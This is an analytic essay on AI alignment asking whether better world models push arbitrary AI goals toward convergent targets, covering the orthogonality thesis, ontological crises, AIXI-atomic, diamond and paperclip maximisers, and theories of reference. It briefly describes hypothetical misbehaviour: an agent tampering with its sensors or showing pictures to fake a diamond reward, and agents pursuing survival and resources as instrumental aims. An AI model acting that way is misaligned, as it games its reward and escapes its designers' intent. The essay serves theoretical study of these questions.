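# Whether better world models push arbitrary AI goals toward natural or convergent targets

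## Goals, world models and the claim of convergence

An artificial agent that pursues a goal has some model of the world, and its goal refers to things in that model. When a better model replaces the old one, as relativity replaced Newtonian physics, those things may have no counterpart in the new model. What happens to the goal then is an open question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Some writers expect an AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, to end up with a simpler or more universal one once it understands physics well enough. Others expect it to restate the old goal in new terms and go on making paperclips. If different goals do converge on the same few, then knowing that an AI is very intelligent would reveal something about what it wants, even if nobody chose that goal for it, but people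 might or might not like the goals that result.

### What a goal is written in

An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its possible actions. A chess program has a simple one, consisting of the position on the board and the rules for changing it. Every world model has an *ontology*, the set of things and properties that exist according to the model. The chess program's ontology contains squares, pieces and turns, but not the wood a physical chess set is made of. *Ontological refinement* means replacing an ontology with a more accurate or more detailed one.

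A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else (an *instrumental goal*). In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives the example of someone held at gunpoint. The victim's final goal is to avoid being shot, so following the gunman's orders, whatever they are, becomes an instrumental goal. An agent can want something in this sense without feeling anything. Armstrong's working test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals.

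The usual way to make this precise is a *utility function*, which assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), which is the sum over all outcomes *o* of each outcome's probability given that action, multiplied by its utility. Few real systems work like this. Armstrong points out that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no clear and separate utility function. The idealisation is still useful because it shows exactly where a change of world model causes problems.

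The phrase "each possible outcome" causes trouble because the list of outcomes comes from the world model. U is therefore a function from the states of some ontology O to the real numbers, U: O → ℝ. A designer who wants to reward paperclips needs an O whose states contain paperclips, or at least contain something from which the agent can work out how many there are. U is undefined for states of a different ontology.

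Goals about the agent's own sensory input avoid this problem, since a new theory of physics doesn't change what the sensors deliver. Yudkowsky writes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent design, can only have goals of this kind. But designers mostly want something to happen in the world, and an agent that cares only about a sensor's reading has a reason to tamper with the sensor.

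A goal can lose its clear meaning when an agent's world model improves. Suppose an engineer builds an agent with a Newtonian world model and gives it the goal of making two lamps, on two spacecraft, flash at the same moment. Newton's physics has one time for the whole universe, so the utility function can assign 1 to every possible history that contains a simultaneous pair of flashes and 0 to the rest. Then the agent learns special relativity, in which simultaneity depends on how the observer is moving. If the lamps are 300,000 kilometres apart and flash together according to one observer, another observer travelling along the line between them at a tenth of the speed of light will find the flashes about a tenth of a second apart, and both observers will be correct.

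"At the same moment" now needs a frame of reference, which the engineer never specified. If the lamps were at rest relative to each other, their shared frame would be an obvious choice. If the two craft are flying apart, the candidates include each craft's own frame and the frame of the midpoint between them, and the three give different answers. At ten kilometres per second the difference is only about 30 microseconds, so an agent with undemanding standards could ignore it. Relativity doesn't determine which frame the agent should care about, and neither does the old goal, which was defined in an ontology where simultaneity didn't depend on the frame. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its goal is not well defined in its new ontology.

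### The orthogonality thesis

Arguments about where an AI's goals end up usually start from the *orthogonality thesis*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating decimal places of pi forever. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

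Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, splits the orthogonality thesis into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a computationally tractable goal, at least one possible agent optimises for it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal.

He supports both with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humans a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and they would still eat and do whatever science helped. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can ask the same factual questions and act on the same answers. Some goals are hopeless for everyone, such as making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero. People would fail at that too if the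 aliens offered to pay them for it, so an agent's failure at it doesn't count against the thesis.

According to Yudkowsky, the strong form allows some goals to be harder to pursue than others only because the actions that achieve them are harder to find. It would be false if agents also had special difficulty working out how to *go on* pursuing every goal except a favoured few. This matters for refinement, because extra effort in carrying a goal from one ontology to the next would be a difficulty of this kind. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent essay, argues that a paperclip maximiser faces this extra effort because it must keep translating between basic physics and a human-scale category of bent wire, and that rivals that skip the translation may beat it. But the essay doesn't estimate how much effort the translation takes, and it might be negligible for a machine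 capable of running a galaxy.

### Possible and likely

Both of Yudkowsky's forms of the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom's, concern which agents can exist and how well they could work, not which agents will turn up. Bostrom warns in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be logically possible without being easy to build. Armstrong makes the distinction more explicit. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist, but declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His claim therefore doesn't cover what happens to an agent's goal as the agent learns more physics, which is a dynamical question.

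The convergence claim can therefore be true without contradicting the weak thesis. Suppose engineers build a thousand AIs with a thousand different goals, and after each AI has mastered modern physics, 990 of them want the same thing. The weak thesis would still hold, because it requires only that a paperclip maximiser that keeps its goal be possible. But the 990 would be good evidence of what the next AI will want. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (Human Iterations, 2016) makes the general point that a state can exist within the space of minds without being stable or occupying more than an infinitesimal part of the probability.

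The movement of the 990 would count against the strong thesis if keeping the original goals was difficult in itself, but not if the designers were careless and careful ones could have kept the goals fixed with no extra difficulty.

People who know the thesis often confuse the two questions. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the result plainly depends on the phrasing, but the confusion is understandable, since "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics. The post's central complaint, that arguments for the possibility of strange minds have almost no bearing on how probable they are, seems right.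 Bostrom himself believes in at least one correlation, since he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values.

Armstrong argues directly against a strong version of convergence, which holds that all superintelligences that humans design would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the present range of human motivations. Someone with a goal G who can build a superintelligence, and who suspects that its goals will drift, will try hard to prevent this. A self-improving AI with goal G will do the same, because a successor with other goals would do less for G. Convergence requires nearly all such efforts to fail, for the vast majority of goals, even when the builder foresees the problem.

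This is a good argument against "all" but a much weaker one against "most", which is roughly the objection in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. It also assumes that the builder knows what keeping G would involve. The engineer with the two lamps may be determined to keep her agent loyal to simultaneity, but she doesn't know whose clock should count. During refinement, nobody has yet settled what the goal now means, so wanting to protect it doesn't help.

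### What refinement can do to a goal

A change of ontology might leave the content of a goal intact. In that case, the agent finds a *rebinding*, a restatement of the goal in the new ontology's terms, and the restated goal favours the same outcomes wherever the old model was roughly right. For two lamps at rest relative to each other, "simultaneous" can be restated as "simultaneous in their shared frame", and the engineer would probably never notice the change.

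The goal might instead become undefined, because no restatement of it is better than the others or because the thing it was about turns out not to exist. The utility function then returns nothing. Depending on how the agent was built, it might freeze, act at random, or keep using the old model for its values and the new one for everything else.

Refinement could also move the goal somewhere unpredictable. Two lamp agents with the same goal and the same physics could adopt the clocks of different craft, with one choosing the left-hand craft only because it came first in a list. Human Iterations argues that science requires openness to such drift. On its account, humans survive changes of worldview because their values are loose and many-sided, and a mind too rigid to drift could not do the radical inquiry that would make it dangerous. This is a conjecture from human psychology, and it leaves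 open where the drift leads. Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" also fits this outcome, since it holds that values shift as understanding improves but don't all arrive at one point.

Finally, refinement could move the goal toward a target that many other goals are also moving toward. Only this last possibility is the *convergence claim*. Such a target is an *attractor*, meaning that goals reach it from many starting points and stay once they are there. A durable goal is not necessarily an attractor, because other goals may not move toward it.

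Armstrong argues that evidence that goals are fragile doesn't necessarily support convergence. If designers miss the goals they aim for, accidents and faulty engineering could just as well produce a wider range of goals than intended as a narrower one. An argument for convergence therefore has to explain why the range would narrow. One possible explanation comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky reports, with some doubt about the exact wording, that Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable when a powerful AI with limited computing resources reflects on itself. Goals about sense data might remain stable while goals about the outside world do not. Christiano doesn't regard this as the most likely case, and even if it were true, a very large number of different goals could still be stable.

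### Where the goals might go

Those who expect better world models to narrow the range of AI goals disagree about which goals would remain. One proposal is that these goals would be about a physical kind or pattern. This could be a *natural kind* such as gold, whose members share an underlying nature that doesn't depend on human interests, or a *squiggle*, a small physical structure of no worth to humans that an AI tries to make as many of as possible. The argument for squiggles is that a more intelligent AI compresses its representations, including its goal, and that the most compact goals it can express are about such structures.

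Another proposal is a simple physical quantity, such as energy or entropy. The natural source for both proposals is the physicist Max Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which argues that the only programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined are those in purely physical terms, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy. His argument is about which goals would last, and it doesn't show that other goals turn into them.

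The remaining proposal is that goals end up at *instrumentally convergent aims*, such as survival and gaining resources, which help with almost any final goal. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to pursue these as means. The philosopher Nick Land goes much further, saying that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" (quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*).

The same three questions apply to any of these destinations, whether the initial goal concerned diamonds, souls or the temperature of a gas. The first is what moves the goal. It could be the need for a definition, a pressure toward simplicity, or competition between agents, and these work differently. Competition, for instance, can make one goal common across a population without changing any single agent's goal, so it is a different mechanism from refinement even where the outcome looks the same. The second question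 is whether different starting goals end in the same place. Answering it requires at least two goals that began apart, because a single goal that changes under better physics can't settle the matter, however dramatic the change. The third is whether the result would resemble anything humans value. Believers in convergence are often the least reassuring on this point. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* identifies the growth of intelligence itself as the attractor and does not promise that it would leave room for people.

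## Diamonds: translating a goal into a better physics

A goal that already refers to a natural kind should have the best chance of surviving new physics, if any goal about the outside world can. The standard example is an agent that wants as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the website where Yudkowsky explained problems in AI alignment, measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. Diamond was chosen because it can be defined this precisely. Nobody can define happiness precisely in any ontology, so if an AI told to produce happiness produced something else, the vagueness of the word might be to blame. A similar failure with diamond would be much harder to blame on vagueness. The problem also grants the designer unlimited computing power, which rules out a shortage of computing power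 as an explanation.

Even so, designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since quarks could be made of something nobody has discovered. And even if they do know, they may be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's world model, which to them is a mass of numbers in an unfamiliar format. Undiscovered physics is the clearer example, but Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* predicts that the format will cause trouble earlier in practice, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

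### An agent that believes only in atoms

AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sensory inputs and rewards. It gives simpler programs a higher starting probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A program that predicts the agent's webcam feed perfectly might contain a model of every atom in the room, but nobody has a general rule for counting the diamonds in that model. Rewarding AIXI when diamonds appear on the webcam wouldn't help, because it could hold up pictures of diamonds. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, but these still assign values to histories of what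 the agent did and sensed, not to objects in the world.

Yudkowsky therefore imagines a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses a designer can read. Its programmers know the chemistry of about 1900 but nothing about nuclei. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms, written in the same format, with a type number and a list of bonded atoms for each atom. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. To set other problems aside, the agent runs on a single indestructible computer and can work out what its webcam would show in any simulated universe.

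Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. No simple universe of classical atoms would produce them, but a complicated one would if it contained an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulated quantum physics and fed the output to the agent's webcam. A physicist would find this explanation absurd, but it is the simplest one the agent can consider. The agent therefore adopts it and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe *outside* the simulation. Carbon in our universe does not count toward its goal. We don't know what the agent would do in practice.

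Letting the agent believe in quantum physics would not fix this. Suppose it can consider quantum universes, but the utility function finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns 0. Let *p* be the probability that atoms are fundamental after all, and let D be the number of diamond-bound carbon atoms in that case. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

*p* · E[D | *a*, atoms are fundamental] + (1 − *p*) · 0.

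The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects which action the agent chooses, however small *p* is. Even if *p* is one in a billion, the agent prefers a plan that would add one atom to a diamond if carbon atoms were fundamental to a plan that would turn the real Moon into diamond but add no fundamental carbon atoms. Arbital makes the general point that giving quark universes zero probability produces the same behaviour as giving them all the same utility.

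AIXI-atomic is a problem for the convergence claim because its goal stays the same even if the agent becomes extremely good at predicting experiments. The agent just stops pursuing that goal in the universe it lives in. So better prediction doesn't by itself change a goal. Another part of the agent has to connect the goal to the new model, and what the goal becomes depends on that part.

### Rebinding, and the trouble with carbon-14

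A designer would like the agent to respond to the discovery of nuclei as a sensible chemist would, by deciding that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its surrounding electrons. The agent should then rewrite its utility function to match. An agent with this rebinding rule gives nuclear physics a probability close to 1 and can count diamonds in a nuclear universe, so it prefers the plan for the Moon.

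The rule is hard to state in general. One idea is to have the agent ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it also needs a definition of "programmer". If that definition mentions classical atoms, the agent can no longer find anyone to ask once it adopts a better physics. A more promising idea is to attach the goal to a high-level concept of diamond, so that the agent could revise the lower-level details as it learned more. Any realistic agent would use high-level concepts, because it would not model everything at the level of atoms. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. The approach works only if the high-level concept stays stable as the details change, which theories of natural abstraction try to explain.

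Suppose somebody finds a rule, and the agent then learns that nuclei also contain neutrons. About 99 per cent of carbon atoms on Earth have six neutrons, and most of the rest have seven. Roughly one in a trillion is carbon-14, which has eight and is radioactive. Half of any sample of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Does a carbon-14 atom bonded to four other carbon atoms count as diamond?

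Physicists can tell the agent everything about this atom, including its mass, lifetime and the bonds it forms, without telling it whether the atom counts as carbon. Defining carbon as "nuclei with six protons" includes the atom, while defining it as "nuclei like those in nearly all the carbon anyone has examined", meaning six protons and six neutrons, excludes it. Both definitions match the old one wherever it was clear, because the old ontology had no neutrons.

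A third possible definition of carbon, by atomic weight, has historical precedent. Mendeleev, who arranged the elements into the periodic table, wrote in 1869 that atomic weight belongs to carbon itself and not to coal or diamond, in a passage that Weisberg, Needham and Hendry quote in *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*. A designer who followed Mendeleev might have identified carbon by its weight of about 12. That definition excludes carbon-14, because it weighs almost exactly as much as ordinary nitrogen.

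*Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds* (Hendry, 2006) describes how chemists settled the same question after they discovered isotopes, atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. Friedrich Paneth argued in 1916 that nuclear charge, the number of protons, should define an element, because isotopes undergo the same chemical reactions. In 1923 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry proposed a redefinition to deal with isotopes, after which two atoms with the same number of protons counted as the same element even if their masses differed. Some chemists thought nuclear charge was a matter for physicists. In the 1930s Ida Noddack pointed out that electrolysis can separate the isotopes of hydrogen, so they aren't chemically identical, and proposed a system of some 260 "isotope-elements" instead.

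Philosophers still disagree about whether the chemists made a discovery or a decision. Joseph LaPorte thinks they made a decision, because earlier usage had left the matter open. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, also argues from isotopes that the meaning of a word like "gold" can leave some cases unsettled. Hendry disagrees, arguing that Lavoisier, the founder of modern chemistry, used element names for whatever survives chemical change and explains how compounds behave, and that nuclear charge explains nearly all of that behaviour. Hydrogen is the exception that makes it tempting to count isotopes as different elements. Heavy water, which contains hydrogen with an extra neutron, slows some metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, enough to kill fish. In chlorine, a much heavier element, two extra neutrons slow reactions by only about one per cent.

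Hendry's argument seems the stronger one for chemistry, but it doesn't help the diamond maximiser because it depends on Lavoisier's purposes. Lavoisier wanted names that explained reactions, and given that interest, the laws of nature pick out nuclear charge. AIXI-atomic's utility function counts objects labelled 6 and contains no such interest, so the laws of nature can't pick out a property for it. A designer could add an interest by telling the agent to care about whatever explains carbon's chemical behaviour. The designer could also stipulate six protons and "any number of neutrons", as Arbital does in defining the goal, but only someone who already knows about neutrons can write that.

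The choice may matter very little in practice. Suppose an agent can turn one element into another, has a limited supply of matter, and wants as many carbon atoms in diamond as possible. It will make carbon-12 whether or not carbon-14 is allowed, because the same mass of material yields a sixth more atoms as carbon-12 than as carbon-14. If the designer measured diamond by weight instead, the agent would not have this reason to avoid carbon-14. Before isotopes were discovered, nobody needed to choose between counting atoms and weighing them, because people thought all carbon atoms weighed the same.

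The stakes are higher for other categories. Arbital compares carbon-14 with a chimpanzee. People who care about persons can learn every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much of that concern extends to the chimpanzee. Redefining "person" in terms of parts of the brain settles that question, whether or not anyone notices.

So natural kinds don't determine a unique goal. The element carbon and the isotope carbon-12 are both natural kinds, and physics gives no reason to want one rather than the other. It does considerably narrow the sensible candidates, excluding ones like "carbon, or else jade", but the remaining candidates depend on the starting goal. A gold maximiser would end up with either the element that has 79 protons or gold's one stable isotope, and neither is closer to diamond than its original goal was. Even if every goal settled on a natural kind, there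 would still be at least as many possible goals as there are elements.

### De Blanc's translation procedure

In 2011, de Blanc published a formula for rebinding in very small worlds, so Arbital's claim that there are no candidate formulas is a little too strong. He calls the formula ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. But every step is explicit, so one can check whether anything in it favours simple or natural goals.

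He starts with two models of the same environment. In each, the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to its next state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. A matrix T*ˣ* holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action *x*, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The designer has defined the utility function U on the states of the old model, O₀. The new model, O₁, may have a different number of states but has the same actions and sensors.

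De Blanc then looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be probabilistic, so a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. He also uses a map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse. The map shouldn't depend on how the states are labeled, and if the two models have nearly the same structure, it should nearly preserve that structure.

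To test a pair of maps, take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict what action *x* will do, and translate the prediction back. The result, φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ, should be close to the new model's own prediction, T₁*ˣ*. The same test should work in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings after translation. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He adds up the divergences for all the columns of each matrix, and picks the maps that minimise the total:

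Σ*ₓ* D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ*ₓ* D(T₀*ˣ* ‖ φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The displayed formula in his paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which must be a slip, since the matrices would then have the wrong sizes. His text describes the terms correctly.)

The new utility function is U∘φ, which means the agent translates a new state into old states and averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

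His worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right and can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search started from random maps between the old and new squares and improved them by small steps. It found several solutions that no small step could improve, so the outcome depended on where the search began. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square almost evenly between the second and third old squares.

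De Blanc tries only the goal of standing at the right end. The table adds two other goals, translated with the same map.

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Old goal: right end | Old goal: third square | Old goal: second square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
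| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent still walks to the right end, as we would hope. The other two also keep goals close to their old ones, and all three still aim for different places.

We would expect this from the formula, because U does not appear in the quantity that de Blanc minimises. The agent chooses the map by comparing predictions and only then applies it to the goal, so a goal that assigned random numbers to the squares would go through the same map as "stand at the right end". The method does not favour maps that produce a simple utility function, or one that refers to a natural kind.

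Averaging does bring goals together slightly. Suppose agents use de Blanc's two maps to translate their goals from four squares to five and back ten times. The agent that wanted the third square ends up valuing the second and third squares at about 0.43 and 0.48, and the agent that wanted the second square values them at about 0.47 and 0.45. Both are now close to wanting to be anywhere in the middle. The goal of standing at the right end survives practically unchanged, because the sensors identify that square directly. A long series of refinements might blur goals in a similar way, weakening distinctions that the sensors can't confirm. An agent could easily prevent this by keeping its original utility function and always translating directly from the original model to the latest one, so that it averaged only once.

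The procedure's answer about carbon-14 would depend on the agent's equipment. If the agent could only run chemical reactions, a carbon-14 atom would behave almost exactly like the old model's carbon and would map to it. If the agent could also weigh single atoms, the match would be worse, and the atom might count as part carbon and part something else. It seems odd that getting a better instrument should change what an agent wants when its goal was only about diamond.

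### Rescuing the utility function

De Blanc's method assumes that the agent ought to carry its old goal over. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends that assumption with a deliberately simple example in which people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to *be* warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Physicists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People might despair because there is no such thing as heat, only particles. Or they might conclude that the moving particles are the heat, so a warm summer is exactly as good as it was before. Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction as a default, which means valuing the parts that turn out to make up a valued thing, in that arrangement, as much as the thing itself.

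He presents this as advice, not as a forecast. Someone confused about heat could resolve the confusion by erasing all feeling for warmth, or by coming to value the motion of particles. Both outcomes are consistent, and a person who had reached either would not want to switch, so a desire for consistency gives the confused person no reason to choose one over the other. Yudkowsky appeals instead to an intuition that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing at all. Humans may share that intuition, but an AI has it only if its design or training put it there. The version of AIXI-atomic that assigns 0 to every quantum universe is in much the same position as the person who has erased all feeling for warmth, because its values give it no reason to change.

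Even as advice, the principle is sometimes not enough. If people had lumped the heat of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, and then learned that the two have different causes, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both. And if they had explicitly theorized that heat was good because of caloric, a fluid that early chemists believed in, they would be wrong to look for the nearest real fluid. They should instead return to their original feeling about warmth and start again from there, which an AI with a handwritten utility function can't do because it has no such feeling.

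Heat is also among the most favourable examples in physics. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, sorts changes of ontology by difficulty and puts heat among the easy ones, because a single law connects the old term with the new. Pain is harder, since different brain states can produce it. The hardest changes are like the one from Newton's mass to Einstein's, where Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend in arguing that the old and new concepts have no logical connection.

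### Warps

A goal stated in terms of mass can go wrong when relativity replaces Newtonian physics, even though physicists understand that change well. In Newtonian physics, observers agree on an object's mass however they are moving, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Relativity has no version of mass with both properties. Rest mass is the same for all observers, but a diamond has slightly less of it than its separate atoms would, by less than one part in a billion, because the atoms released energy when they bonded. Energy does add up if the energy of the bonds is included, but observers moving at different speeds disagree about it. An agent whose goal was to maximize the total mass of diamond must therefore give up one of the two properties. If it chooses rest mass, it makes diamonds, but if it chooses energy as measured from its own computer, it also has a reason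 to accelerate them to nearly the speed of light.

Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, thinks this is the normal situation. The ideal translation would be a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure exactly, so that working something out in the new theory and then translating gives the same result as translating first and working it out in the old one. Real changes in physics don't allow that. Some "warp" is necessary, as when someone has to match a remembered floor plan to a house that has more rooms, connected differently. One can measure the warp, for example with de Blanc's sum of divergences, and choose the translation with the least. But somebody has to choose the measure, and Taylor regards that choice as more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

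De Blanc's formula gives every action and every column of the matrices equal weight, though no fact about corridors requires this. A designer who cared more about predicting some actions than others could weight them differently, which might produce a different map and therefore give the agent a different goal.

Taylor concludes that the strong orthogonality thesis is false, because an agent's utility function has to change along with its ontology as it gets smarter, and nobody has a satisfactory way to translate the old function into the new ontology. That seems too quick. The lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that none exists, and Taylor would drop the argument if someone found one. Many warps are also tiny, and hardly any agent would behave differently over a billionth of a diamond's mass. The warps matter more for agents powerful enough to reach extreme situations, such as diamonds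 moving near the speed of light, where reasonable measures of diamond that used to agree would lead to very different actions. Even then, a designer can pick a measure in advance, and the agent can follow it without any special difficulty. The resulting goal may differ from what the designer intended, but the strong thesis doesn't require them to match.

Taylor's point does show that physics leaves part of the translation open, so goals can diverge. Two diamond maximisers with different measures of warping could learn the same physics and pursue different things. A measure could also include a penalty for complicated utility functions, and then many goals might well shift toward simple ones. But the penalty would cause that shift, and an agent without it could understand the physics just as well.

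## Paperclips: goals that name a human artifact

Diamond can be defined in terms of physics, even if some details are left open. But a paperclip is a piece of bent wire that people use to hold papers together, and physics doesn't distinguish it from any other bent wire. Taylor suggests that paperclips matter most to agents of roughly human intelligence and "become more ontologically unnatural at higher intelligence levels". If so, an agent that began by wanting paperclips might find, once it understood the world well enough, that they were no longer a category worth distinguishing.

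Taylor is surely right about the lower end of the scale. A beetle can't want paperclips, because it has no concept of paper. Taylor's claim about the upper end is more doubtful. An agent that knew all the physics could predict the motion of atoms without the category, but it would need the category to predict what people order from stationers and what they mean when they ask for a paperclip. So the agent would probably keep the concept, at least while there were people or their records to understand. It is less clear what the concept would cover, and whether the agent would still want those things. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what words for artifacts cover, mostly using pencils as their example.

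### How a word can follow a sample

On a traditional view, a speaker who understands a word has a description in mind, and the word applies to whatever fits it. Around 1970 the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words for natural kinds work differently. In his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that its lakes and seas contain a liquid whose long chemical formula he shortens to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water".

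Putnam supposes that in 1750 an Earthman called Oscar has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings. Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and his double's applies to XYZ, although nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart and chemists will need about another fifty years to discover the difference. So what the word applies to can't depend only on what is in the speaker's head.

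What a word refers to depends partly on samples. When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", the word covers anything that is the same liquid as what's in the glass, provided that most of what the community calls water is that liquid too. If the glass contains gin, the definition fails. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of research. Reference also depends on other people. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms, because he can rely on speakers who know the difference.

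LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, illustrates this *causal theory of reference* with Henry Osborn, who published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905 for the species of a particular fossil. The fossil was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, so pointing at it wouldn't have settled which of these kinds the name covered. Osborn settled this by specifying that he was naming the species. Kripke also held that a kind's underlying nature is essential to it, so that nothing could have been water without being H₂O. *Externalism without Essentialism* recounts how Putnam later distanced himself from this claim, but the account of reference doesn't obviously need it.

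A goal defined by a sample seems unusually robust to new discoveries, but it still depends on which properties count as important. An agent in 1750, given a flask of water and told to make more of the same liquid, could discover hydrogen and oxygen without losing track of its goal. However, Putnam counts two samples as the same liquid when they agree in *important* properties, and he says that importance depends on people's interests. People usually care what a liquid consists of, but someone who was using XYZ as water might still reasonably call it water. The agent would need an interest of its own to decide such cases, as the diamond maximiser did with carbon-14.

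### The dispute about pencils

Putnam thought that his account also covered artifacts. He uses an example from Rogers Albritton, in which we cut pencils open and find nerves, then watch them spawn offspring that grow into full-sized pencils. We could then say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, so the word can't simply mean "manufactured writing tool". In Putnam's view it means whatever has the same nature as the ordinary pencils around us. He admits that people could also use the word by a single criterion, as they use "hunter" for anyone who hunts, and then they would say that there were no pencils after all.

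Marconi (2013), in *Pencils Have a Point*, notes that Putnam never specified the nature of a pencil. Putnam can't have meant chemical composition, since a spoon may be made of iron, aluminium or silver. But an artificial agent might treat "paperclip" as a word like "gold". The hidden structure of an ordinary paperclip is that of steel, so the agent might then cast steel in solid blocks. Its goal would have become something close to a natural kind, as some believers in convergence predict. But the change would come from a wrong assumption about the word, and learning more physics would neither cause nor correct it.

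Stephen Schwartz argued in 1978 that Putnam's pencil example proves very little. According to Marconi, Schwartz pointed out that someone who uses "pencil" purely by description could still apply it to the organisms, as long as they were pencil-shaped and could write. Schwartz also denied that artifact kinds have any underlying nature that could determine what a word refers to, since nobody does laboratory research to find out what a sloop is.

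He later added a better argument. Suppose pencils turn out to be alien spying devices that never wrote anything, and the aliens had deluded us into thinking they did. We would still need something to write with, so we would probably put graphite into wooden sticks and think we finally had real pencils. We would keep the old description of a pencil even after discovering that nothing had ever fitted it. "Water" is different, because once people know that water is H₂O, no other liquid can qualify by looking and tasting right. Marconi knows of no reply to this argument, and thinks it works because people can manufacture things to fit the description. By contrast, if cats turned out to be Martian robots, we couldn't make a genuine cat.

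Hilary Kornblith defended Putnam's side in *Referring to artifacts* (1980). As Güngör (2023) describes this approach, an artifact's function determines what its name covers, much as atomic structure does for gold. In one of Kornblith's examples, a Martian refers to our doorstops without any substantive idea of what a doorstop is.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, accepts that the Martian can do this, but only because somebody on Earth already has the idea. She doesn't think function can define the kind. A broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, while a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok could cook dinner without being a wok. Using *intended* function instead handles both cases, but it excludes chairs made purely for show. Intending to copy existing things isn't enough either, because a madman who makes a small pile of dirt and declares it a chair hasn't made a chair.

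For Thomasson, a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if its maker largely succeeded in making what they intended, and only if their idea of the kind largely matched that of some group of earlier makers, if there were any. So the makers can't all be badly wrong about what they are making, though everyone could be wrong about gold. She would say the alien spying devices were never pencils, because the aliens who made them did not have pencils in mind.

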